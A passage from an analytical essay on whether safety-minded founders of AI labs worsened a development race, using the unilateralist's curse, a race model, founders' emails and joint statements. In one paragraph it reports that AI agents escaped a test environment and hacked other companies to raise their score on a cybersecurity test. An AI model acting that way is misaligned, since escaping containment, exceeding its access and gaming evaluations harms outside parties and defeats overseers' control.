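Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They might hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of the paper's examples, the typical error in an estimate of an action's value is 1. A lone person should act whenever her estimate is above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. *Rational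 Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the idea that the curse affects every kind of agent. A founder who took the curse into account would ask why others who could have started her lab had decided against it.

Deciding who gets to vote is awkward. According to the paper, some people can't undertake a project because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A poll of those who could found a lab would leave out many of the people with the strongest doubts.

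*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, arguing that even its proponents concede that history is against it. This overstates the concession. Bostrom and colleagues say it's unclear whether conformity would have done more good than harm in the past, since much progress came from mavericks, but they add that we may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures.

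A more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the curse against the labs is that it applies equally to people who can block a good plan. If five labs all have to agree to a worthwhile pause, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 67 per cent of the time. The curse therefore makes it too likely that somebody starts a lab in the first place, and also too hard for five existing labs to stop together.

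### A model of the race

The unilateralist's curse explains why somebody might build AI, but not why builders would become careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled that carelessness in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published two years before OpenAI's launch.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

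A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. No team in the model prefers a disaster to any other result.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

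The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ set to 1, so that the most a team can gain from skill equals what it can gain by dropping every precaution, the formula gives these results:

| Number of teams | Risk if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Risk if a rival's success is worth half one's own (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
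| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how much distrust matters. Two teams that could accept each other's success take every precaution, but if neither could accept the other's, disaster is as likely as not.

More information also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If the two hostile teams learn how capable they both are, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. They conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

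The model doesn't include a founder who offers a more careful team, since all its teams have the same attitudes and none decides whether to enter. But it suggests that if she insists on more safety than her rivals, she will win less often, and that if she matches them, her good intentions will make no difference to the risk. Her best case is that her presence would change the other teams, for example by making them trust one another more or by persuading them to accept common rules.

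### What the founders said

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, about six months before OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit.

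This is the norm almost word for word, except that Altman wrote "someone other than Google" rather than "careful people". Musk was more explicit about what was wrong with Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the model's terms, his enmity was close to 1. He wrote this after OpenAI had started, so it is better evidence of why he wanted to keep competing than of why he began. He feared here that DeepMind would have too much power, not that it would skip its safety tests, so two founders could agree that careful people should go first but mean different things by "careful".

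Some people at OpenAI did not want a contest, and their plans suggest that they took the danger seriously. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* quotes an email in which Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to get people talking about a win for humanity rather than for any one company. A timeline published by OpenAI shows that in November 2015 Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

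The emails about money show how a group like this could get drawn into a race. According to OpenAI's account of its dispute with Musk, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", and they announced $1 billion. OpenAI says it then realised that AGI would take far more resources than it had first imagined. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes a later email in which Musk argued that only Tesla, his car company, could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the probability of being a counterweight was small.

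A group that wants to be a counterweight to a rival has to keep up with it, so the amount of money OpenAI thought it needed depended partly on Google's spending. OpenAI published some of these messages to defend itself against Musk, and it had an interest in showing that costs forced its turn towards profit and that Musk had supported the change. But the messages from 2015 are harder to dismiss, because Altman wasn't writing for the public.

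Anthropic, too, was reportedly founded out of distrust of OpenAI's leaders. When the company announced its $580 million funding round, its president said it was focusing on having the culture and governance to develop safe AI as it grew. This is thinner evidence than a private email, since companies raising money choose their words carefully. But it fits the pattern. OpenAI's founders had set out to be a better alternative to Google, and within about five years some of their staff wanted one to OpenAI.

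### Would there have been a race anyway?

Profit is an obvious rival explanation. Altman's first email proposed to pay staff like employees of a startup if the project succeeded, and OpenAI later turned to investors. But people who mainly wanted to get rich would be unlikely to found a nonprofit. Profit seems to explain OpenAI's later development better than its founding.

Scientific ambition is harder to rule out. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people, and researchers like that would presumably enjoy working on the hardest problem in their subject. People can be both ambitious and worried, and the norm suits those who are, because it makes work they would love to do their duty as well. Someone can also write an honest email while deceiving themselves about their motives. To separate these motives, we would want to see what founders did when safety and ambition conflicted.

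The most important rival explanation, which appears in Altman's email, is that somebody would have built AI anyway. Facebook opened an AI research lab in 2013, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later called warnings of existential risk "irresponsible". Google had its own AI researchers as well as DeepMind. Companies like these did not need AI safety as a reason to compete, so some kind of race could have happened without the norm.

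OpenAI could still have made the race worse. In the first column of the table, a third hostile team raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent, while a fifth raises it only from 75 to 80. If Google and Facebook were going to race regardless, OpenAI did less damage than it would have as DeepMind's first serious rival, which is what Ben Hoffman thought it was. If another startup would have taken its place, OpenAI may have done no damage, but we can't know what would have happened without it.

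The norm would lead us to expect labs with safety-minded founders to produce new rivals, and we can check whether they do. Musk helped to found OpenAI and announced another AI company in 2023. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence. With OpenAI and Anthropic, that makes four labs whose founders had worried publicly about the dangers of AI, and three of the four came from people who had been at OpenAI. This is more than a coincidence, but it may not tell us much about the norm, because people often leave successful technology companies to start competitors, usually for reasons other than preventing harm. A better test would compare these labs with others of similar size whose founders gave no safety reasons, and see which group produced more breakaways and what the people leaving said about it.

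Critics can draw on Parfit, who argues that we should ask not only whether an act will harm other people, but also whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm them. If five labs make up the race, each might truthfully say that the race would have gone on without it, but the five together can't say this. Parfit's argument answers a founder who can only say that her lab made no difference, but not one who can show that it made the other labs safer.

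### Distrust as part of the cause

In the race model, disagreement helps cause the race that everyone wanted to avoid. If the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had trusted one another completely, they would have had less reason to start separate labs and less reason to hurry. The heterogeneity objection, that critics have mistaken a disagreement for a contradiction, doesn't answer this charge, because the disagreement is already part of the critic's explanation.

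The reply works better for people who never accepted the norm about going first. Builders who distrust each other disagree about who should build AI, while the heterogeneity objection mostly relies on a dispute about whether safety-minded people should build it at all. Someone who always wanted nobody to build AI did not follow the norm, so the race is no sign of a fault in her principles. But a majority of such opponents is no evidence that the community's habits were safe, because the unilateralist's curse applies even if four groups out of five are firmly against building.

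The charge also does not require a group agent. Fraser herself describes a mountain whose paths have worn away because so many people climb it. The climbers rarely meet and hardly coordinate, and no single climber does noticeable damage, but she holds that they are collectively responsible for the erosion. It is harder for labs to deny collective responsibility than it is for the climbers, since there are only a few labs, each makes a noticeable difference, and their founders know one another.

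### Is this still immanent critique?

Someone might say that the critic has changed the subject. She began by accusing AI safety of contradicting its ideals, and now she is predicting that a policy will have bad results. An economist could make the same argument about overfishing without mentioning anybody's ideals.

Parfit considers a similar objection to his own argument, that calling a morality self-defeating because of its results assumes that only results matter. He replies that the morality itself gives people the aims in question. If it didn't matter whether they achieved those aims, their morality would be a set of pointless rules, "intended merely to test our obedience". The critic of the labs likewise judges their race by something the founders say they care about, getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely. To that extent her argument is still immanent. It may also show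 that the norm itself needs to change, as an immanent critique should.

But the argument is persuasive almost entirely because of its claims about consequences. It depends on how many labs there would have been otherwise, how much they distrusted one another, and whether hurrying made them less safe. If safety-minded labs had in fact slowed the race down, the charge would fail, however well the norm fitted Fraser's definition. Fraser could accept this, since the objection is now to the danger and not to the contradiction. The critic has to give up a philosophical label, but evidence could now support or refute her claim.

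She also needs a better norm to replace it. "Nobody should build it" is one candidate, but if only one lab obeyed it, that lab might hand the lead to a more reckless rival. Parfit says that when each of us would do better if we all held back, each of us ought to hold back provided that enough others will too. "Enough" is the smallest number whose joint restraint leaves each of them better off than if nobody had held back. People who can talk to one another can go further by all promising to hold back on condition that the rest make the same promise.

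Applied to AI, this would mean that a careful group should offer to stay out or slow down if its rivals do the same, and start a lab only after they refuse. In his email of May 2015, Altman went straight from saying that nobody can stop AI to saying that someone other than Google should get there first. A founder following Parfit's advice would first have asked Google what it would take for both of them to wait.

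## Which ideals do the factions share, and does building a lab violate them?

The joint statements that people in and around AI safety have signed since 2017 can help show whether those who build labs and those who oppose them share ideals. Signatures are public, so people can be held to what they signed. But organisers word a joint statement partly to attract signatures, and the easiest way to do that is to leave out whatever people disagree about.

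### What people signed

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute condensed a long list of views into draft principles, revised them with the participants, and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported. The fifth of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Others call for planning against catastrophic risks and for strict controls on AI that improves itself. Signatories who build AI agree to cooperate with other teams, but they don't agree to stop building it.

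The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists both Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which shows that they attended but not that they signed. The 90 per cent support for each principle also doesn't guarantee that anybody in the room accepted all 23, since a different tenth could have dissented each time. Even people who signed sometimes agreed for opposite reasons. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to hint that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible.

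In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, but not the leaders of Meta. Altman had criticised the Future of Life Institute's call two months earlier for a six-month pause, saying it lacked technical nuance. The new statement had hardly more nuance, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out, but it did not call for a pause. Its signatories endorsed a view about priorities without committing to any particular action.

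The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, is much more demanding. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and, according to the institute, some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none accepted. The organisers published comments from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk anyway, as Gizmodo's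 *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* reported.

A signatory supports a prohibition but doesn't promise to stop work before there is one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the prohibition as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Finally, in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate, coordinated slowdown, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, so in this case a critic can attribute an ideal to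 the two organisations and not just to people who work there.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that Musk's company, xAI, was the one conspicuous absence. He also quoted a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories disagreed about what should come next. One OpenAI employee wrote that he did not favour stopping, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

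### What a missing signature tells us

Tegmark thinks the 2025 statement separated two camps that the 2023 statement had kept together. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he says one camp wants to race to superintelligence safely, because somebody will get there anyway, and the other does not want to race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls this framing counterproductive.

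Signatures are a poor way to sort people into camps. Tegmark reports that someone at one of the top companies would have signed but feared for his career. The LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, by Ishual and others, describes circulating a separate statement among alignment researchers, most of them outside the labs. Some agreed with it but declined to sign. A few disliked an ambiguous word, others felt that policy was not their business, and others wanted to save the field's political influence for later. Mowshowitz endorses the 2026 letter but recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, which he called deeply flawed.

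The camps also don't match the movements people belong to. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that most of effective altruism was in the racing camp, another answered with a poll of 39 users. Of these, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event occurred. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The first commenter replied that the poll had missed the people with money and power, a fair objection because the sample was small and self-selected.

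### Why the widest ideal convicts nobody

Almost everyone in these disputes accepts that we should make a catastrophe less likely, but this ideal gives them little guidance on how to do so. Two doctors can both want a patient to live while one recommends surgery and the other opposes it. Whichever doctor is wrong has not violated the ideal of saving the patient.

In the same way, founding a lab violates the thin ideal only if the lab makes a catastrophe more likely. That is a claim about the world, and the builders deny it. An invented example shows how far two factions can diverge without either abandoning the ideal:

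| Faction | Risk of catastrophe if it builds a lab | Risk if it does not | What the ideal recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 15% | 20% | Build |
| Opponents | 40% | 30% | Do not build |

The Builders think the lab would reduce the risk by five percentage points, and the Opponents think it would raise it by ten. Each faction acts on its own estimate, so each serves the ideal as well as it can. If either did what the other wanted, it would be taking the course it believes is more dangerous.

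In this example the more worried faction is the one that refuses to build, but it needn't be. By this ideal, the decision depends only on how a new lab would change the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 92 per cent with the lab and 95 per cent without it should build, while someone who puts it at 2 per cent with the lab and 1 per cent without it should not. A lab founder can therefore think a catastrophe very likely and still be consistent, though people often ask founders for their estimate as if a high one would prove hypocrisy.

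A founder violates the thin ideal if she builds a lab that she herself estimates will increase the risk. A founder who ignores everyone else's estimates may also violate it. If a founder gave the two factions' figures equal weight, she would put the risk at 27.5 per cent with the lab and 25 per cent without it, so she shouldn't build. Building would look better only if she gave the Builders' figures more than two thirds of the weight. She therefore needs a reason, other than its being her own side, to think that her side's judgement is about twice as good as the other side's.

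### Do safety-led labs lower the risk?

The case for building a lab depends largely on who would otherwise be in front, which is why Scott Alexander worried about handing the lead to companies such as Facebook. He thought OpenAI would at least try whatever alignment measures researchers had found by then, even if they took time and money. Astral Codex Ten also quotes Hassabis as saying that, close to superintelligence, the best thing might be to stop improving the systems and analyse them in minute detail. A company can do this with the most advanced systems only if it has them.

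Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a detailed case for regulating the most advanced AI, all within five weeks. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed later that month. So many senior people would have been very unlikely to sign it if the leading labs had hired nobody who took the danger seriously. Mowshowitz wrote that the letter noticeably increased his hope, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Neither tends to reassure the public, so their reactions carry some weight.

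Another argument is that safety research benefits from advanced AI. One person Mowshowitz quotes used to think that delay was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He had since been shocked by how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thought that an extra six months might decide how things go. If he is right, extra time is more useful late in AI development than early, and it would make sense to reach the frontier and slow down there, provided that somebody can.

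The opponents doubt this, and can cite the same letter. Its signatories write that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, described the world as locked in a deadly race that no actor is willing to stop. If that is true, the careful labs reached the front but couldn't use the position to go carefully. Alexander worried about Facebook taking the lead, but by 2026 Axios described Hassabis, Altman and Amodei as the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI.

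The opponents also have an alarming example from OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the company revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. The agents had hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

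The escape is good evidence that founders who worry about safety cannot guarantee control of what their company builds. It is weaker evidence that they made the world more dangerous, because another company in OpenAI's place might have had the same accident and carried on training. The letter is similarly limited as evidence for the builders. It suggests that worried people make a lab behave better once a race has begun, which counts in their favour, but it doesn't show whether the race would have been slower or smaller without them.

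Part of the disagreement is about timing. A critic might believe that founding OpenAI in 2015 raised the risk, and also that closing Anthropic tomorrow would raise it if its staff and customers moved to less careful companies. She would then condemn the founding of OpenAI and defend keeping Anthropic open, without changing her principles. The arguments for building a lab are better suited to one that joins a race already under way, because it can influence rivals only if it has some. For a lab that may have started the race, the same arguments require much more confidence about what other people would have done otherwise.

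None of this evidence establishes whether the difference in the table is positive or negative, so reasonable people can still hold either pair of estimates. Nobody knows enough to say that the labs plainly violated the ideal of preventing catastrophe.

### Ideals that specify conduct

Some ideals cover how people should act as well as what they should aim at. A critic can check more directly whether building a lab violates these ideals, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe if there were one fewer lab, but fewer people accept them.

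| Ideal | Who has publicly accepted it | Does founding a lab violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI teams should cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety | Signatories of the Asilomar principles | No, but refusing to cooperate afterwards does |
| We should prepare the means to slow down together | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier"; Anthropic and OpenAI as companies | No, but obstructing those preparations does |
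| Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Many signatories of the 2025 statement | Yes, if the lab is trying to develop superintelligence |

The ideal in the last row goes slightly beyond the 2025 statement. The signatories call for a prohibition, but they could think that nobody has a duty to stop until one exists.

The Asilomar principle forbids less than its heading suggests. Two labs could compete to be first and still satisfy it if they cooperated on safety and neither skimped on testing. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" or their competitors will crush them. If so, critics should ask what the competitors did about safety while they raced. The principle is still fairly demanding because it requires labs to cooperate "actively",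 and a lab that tests its own systems thoroughly but never discusses common standards with its rivals hasn't done that.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that cutting corners on safety is selfish, because the only reason to race ahead at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you. That seems too harsh. A team might skip a test because it sincerely believes that a rival would skip more, and that everyone would be worse off if the rival won. The team would still violate the principle, which calls for cooperating with such a rival. A critic can therefore show that a lab violated it without proving that the lab's founders were greedy.

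The ideal of preparing to slow down together is the most promising common ground, because the factions can agree on it while still disagreeing about labs. Suppose the Builders think a joint, verified slowdown would reduce the risk to 8 per cent, and the Opponents think it would reduce it to 20 per cent. Both would prefer it to what they now recommend, since the Builders put the risk at 15 per cent under their own recommendation and the Opponents put it at 30 per cent under theirs.

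Someone who calls for a collective slowdown while their own company continues at full speed doesn't seem to contradict themselves, just as a rich woman who votes for higher taxes doesn't contradict herself by not sending the treasury a voluntary cheque in the meantime. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should sign the 2025 statement because they have all said they would slow down if they could, or at least, in Amodei's case, that he wished we had more time. A commenter gave an answer that seems right: people who want everyone to act together, but don't intend to act alone, need a statement that makes this condition explicit, or signing will look hypocritical.

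She would contradict herself if she also paid lobbyists to defeat the tax. That gives critics a practical way to test the companies that endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work on the tools, and Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for them. We can check whether they put staff on that work, let outsiders verify what they are training, and support the relevant laws when these become inconvenient. (Whether a company has kept its own separate pledges is another matter.)

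So the heterogeneity objection succeeds for the ideal that would condemn labs most directly, since the people who run the labs never accepted it. It fails for cooperation, which builders and opponents have both endorsed in some form. But a company that endorsed a letter in 2026 accepted a standard for its conduct from then on, and a critic can't assume that its founders accepted the same standard when they started it.

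### Do they mean the same thing by "safety"?

Two people can sign the same statement about safety and mean different things by the word. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, describes one way this can happen. Gallie imagined a sport in which the champion is the team that plays best, not the one that wins the most matches. Some supporters value speed, others strategy or strength, and each group insists that its own team plays the game as it should be played. No rule can settle the argument, but their disagreement is real because they are all arguing about how to play the same game well.

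Gallie thought that concepts such as art and democracy meet several conditions. The word must express approval, and the thing it describes must have several parts that people can rank differently. What counts as a good example must be open to revision as circumstances change. The rival users know that others dispute their usage, and all claim to follow the same original example.

"Safety" meets several of these conditions. Everybody is in favour of it, and it has many parts, including reliable behaviour, protection against theft, and human control. People also keep trying to broaden its meaning. John Havens of the IEEE, an engineers' association, told Conn that we have to re-imagine what safety standards mean and include people's values and personal data. The shared original example is harder to identify. The best candidate may be the field's common early hope for a very powerful AI that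 reliably does people good. The builders and their opponents can both claim to be pursuing it.

The two factions may not have different concepts of safety, though. If the Builders came to accept the Opponents' figures, 40 per cent with the lab and 30 without, most would presumably admit that founding it was unsafe. To that extent, they disagree about the numbers rather than about what "safe" means.

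Suppose the Opponents accepted the Builders' figures, a 15 per cent chance of disaster with the lab and 20 per cent without it. Some would change sides, but others would say that nothing with a 15 per cent chance of disaster is safe, whatever the alternative. Nate Soares makes a similar point in a criticism of "Pacing the Frontier" that Mowshowitz reproduces. Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. Tegmark prefers to compare AI with medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

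The builders tend to use "safe" to mean safer than what would otherwise happen, and their opponents tend to use it to mean safe enough. Whether building a lab violates the ideal of safety depends on which meaning is used. Suppose that 6 of the Builders' 15 percentage points of risk come from their own AI and the other 9 from their rivals. By founding the lab, they have cut the danger from other people from 20 points to 9 and added 6 of their own, which makes the world safer in the comparative sense. But they have also, by their own estimate, built a machine with a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Being safer than the alternative does not make it safe enough, just as a regulator would not license an airline only because its planes crash less often than a competitor's would have.

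If Gallie's account fits, a critic can't win the argument by appealing to the definition of "safety". She has to argue that "safe enough" is the better standard for a technology that could kill people who never agreed to the risk. The builders have to argue that it makes little sense to refuse to compare their machine with the alternative when someone else will build one anyway. Both are arguments about ethics, and a builder who loses has still followed his own standard, even though it was the wrong one.

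People can also use a contested word less respectably, by letting different audiences understand it differently. Soares suspects that the phrase "address emerging risks" in the 2026 letter lets the public think of AI models that break out of test environments, while the signatories are thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, and defends it because it allows more people to sign. That may be good politics, but Gallie's supporters know what they are arguing about, and the public here may not. A lab could do something similar with the word "safe" if it justified its existence by saying it was safer than its rivals, then told the public simply that its AI was safe. A critic could object to that without accepting the Opponents' estimates or their concept of safety.

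## What about people, companies and funders who acted on both sides?

Someone who warned against building dangerous AI and then helped to build it can't reply that critics have mixed up two groups of people. Neither can a company or a foundation, since each can hold a view and act on it. Critics accuse the foundation Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Anthropic of contradicting themselves in this way. All four have said that advanced AI carries serious risks and have helped to build it. They may have a good defence, but it has to rest on their own reasons for doing both.

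### Hypocrisy and its near relations

In "Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness" (1994), Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton distinguish four kinds of hypocrisy: pretending to be better than one is, blaming others for faults one shares, failing to practise what one preaches, and moral complacency. They think all four come from not taking morality seriously. By that standard, the father who texts while driving may be weak rather than hypocritical if he is ashamed of it and trying to stop.

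R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite exposes other people to the discomfort of criticism while sparing himself, and so treats his own comfort as more important than theirs. His account suggests asking whether someone who condemns others is willing to turn the same criticism on himself. Ordinary people seem to apply a similar test. In experiments that the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2017, people were much more forgiving of someone who condemned a bad habit if he admitted to having it.

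Other behaviour can look hypocritical without being so. A smoker who quits and campaigns against cigarettes has changed her mind. A traveller who packs both sun cream and an umbrella is hedging because he doesn't know what the weather will be. Nuns who buy shares in an arms manufacturer so that they can speak at its annual meeting are trying to influence the company.

We can check each of these explanations, but each needs different evidence. If the smoker really changed her mind, she shouldn't still be buying cigarettes. The traveller must have been unsure about the weather when he packed, not only after it rained. The nuns need to show that they spoke at the meeting and that what they said had some chance of working. Offering all three explanations for one act is also suspicious, since a person who was hedging all along had no need to change her mind.

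### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that its programme for reducing the risks of advanced AI would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. But in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was then on advancing AI research. It also listed Scott Alexander's essay against open-source AI among its sources, so it knew of at least one serious objection to OpenAI's plans.

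Open Philanthropy said openly that it was buying influence. It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but that the case for the grant depended on the accompanying partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research. The foundation reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on risk.

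This shows little sign of pretence. But the choice is harder to defend because OpenAI had originally approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement instead. A grant for safety research alone would have fitted the foundation's ideal more clearly. General support was justified only if the influence was worth more than any harm from helping OpenAI to advance AI.

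Ben Hoffman, who was already arguing that OpenAI made humanity less safe, thought the influence ran the other way. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that, besides money, OpenAI was getting Open Philanthropy's backing as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, a young researcher who wondered whether OpenAI was a good place to work could take the grant as a sign that it was.

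The foundation promised to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, which was a fair test. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what difference any director makes. Someone in the discussion also recalled that Sam Altman was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined in. If so, OpenAI hardly needed the money, and the grant can't have sped it up much. That counts in the foundation's favor, but it also means the foundation could not have gained much leverage by threatening to withdraw the money.

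Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemates, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, which rebuts a charge of concealment but doesn't make anyone's judgement of his housemates more reliable.

When Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and MIRI in 2017, the two weren't yet opponents. That October, it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's leaders later became some of the harshest critics of the labs, but they had publicly welcomed OpenAI, and MIRI was a research institute rather than a campaign. The foundation was funding two approaches to AI risk, with eight times as much money for OpenAI as for MIRI.

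### When it makes sense to fund both sides

A funder could fund both sides of a dispute without contradicting herself. As a hypothetical example, suppose she thinks a lab has a 70 per cent chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a 30 per cent chance of increasing it by 3. The expected effect of funding the lab is a reduction of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points.

She can also fund a campaign for strict rules on labs. The campaign cuts the risk by 2 points if labs are harmful, but hinders them and adds 0.5 points if they are helpful. In expectation, it reduces the risk by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. If the two effects simply add up, she does best by funding both.

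| What she funds | Change in risk if the lab is helpful (70%) | Change in risk if the lab is harmful (30%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab only | −2 | +3 | −0.5 |
| Campaign only | +0.5 | −2 | −0.25 |
| Both | −1.5 | +1 | −0.75 |

The funder acts on one set of beliefs throughout, though the lab's director and the campaign's director may think she is mad. By her own estimate, each grant makes a catastrophe less likely.

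The result depends on what the campaign does. Suppose it merely cancels the lab's effect, adding 2 points of risk if the lab is helpful and removing 3 if the lab is harmful. The funder would then pay for both and leave the risk unchanged, when funding only the lab would have cut it by half a point. To be worth funding alongside a lab, a campaign has to be selective. For example, it could push for a rule that every lab must pass an outside safety test, which might delay a careful lab by a few weeks and stop a careless one altogether. A campaign that only makes it harder for the funder's own lab to hire is closer to the one that cancels the lab's effect.

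With these numbers, she should fund only the campaign if she is less than 60 per cent confident that the lab would be helpful, only the lab if she is more than 80 per cent confident, and both if she is in between. The shared house could bias that confidence. If friendship had raised it to 70 per cent when a detached judge would have said 55, she would fund both, but by the judge's figures the lab grant would add a quarter of a point to the risk.

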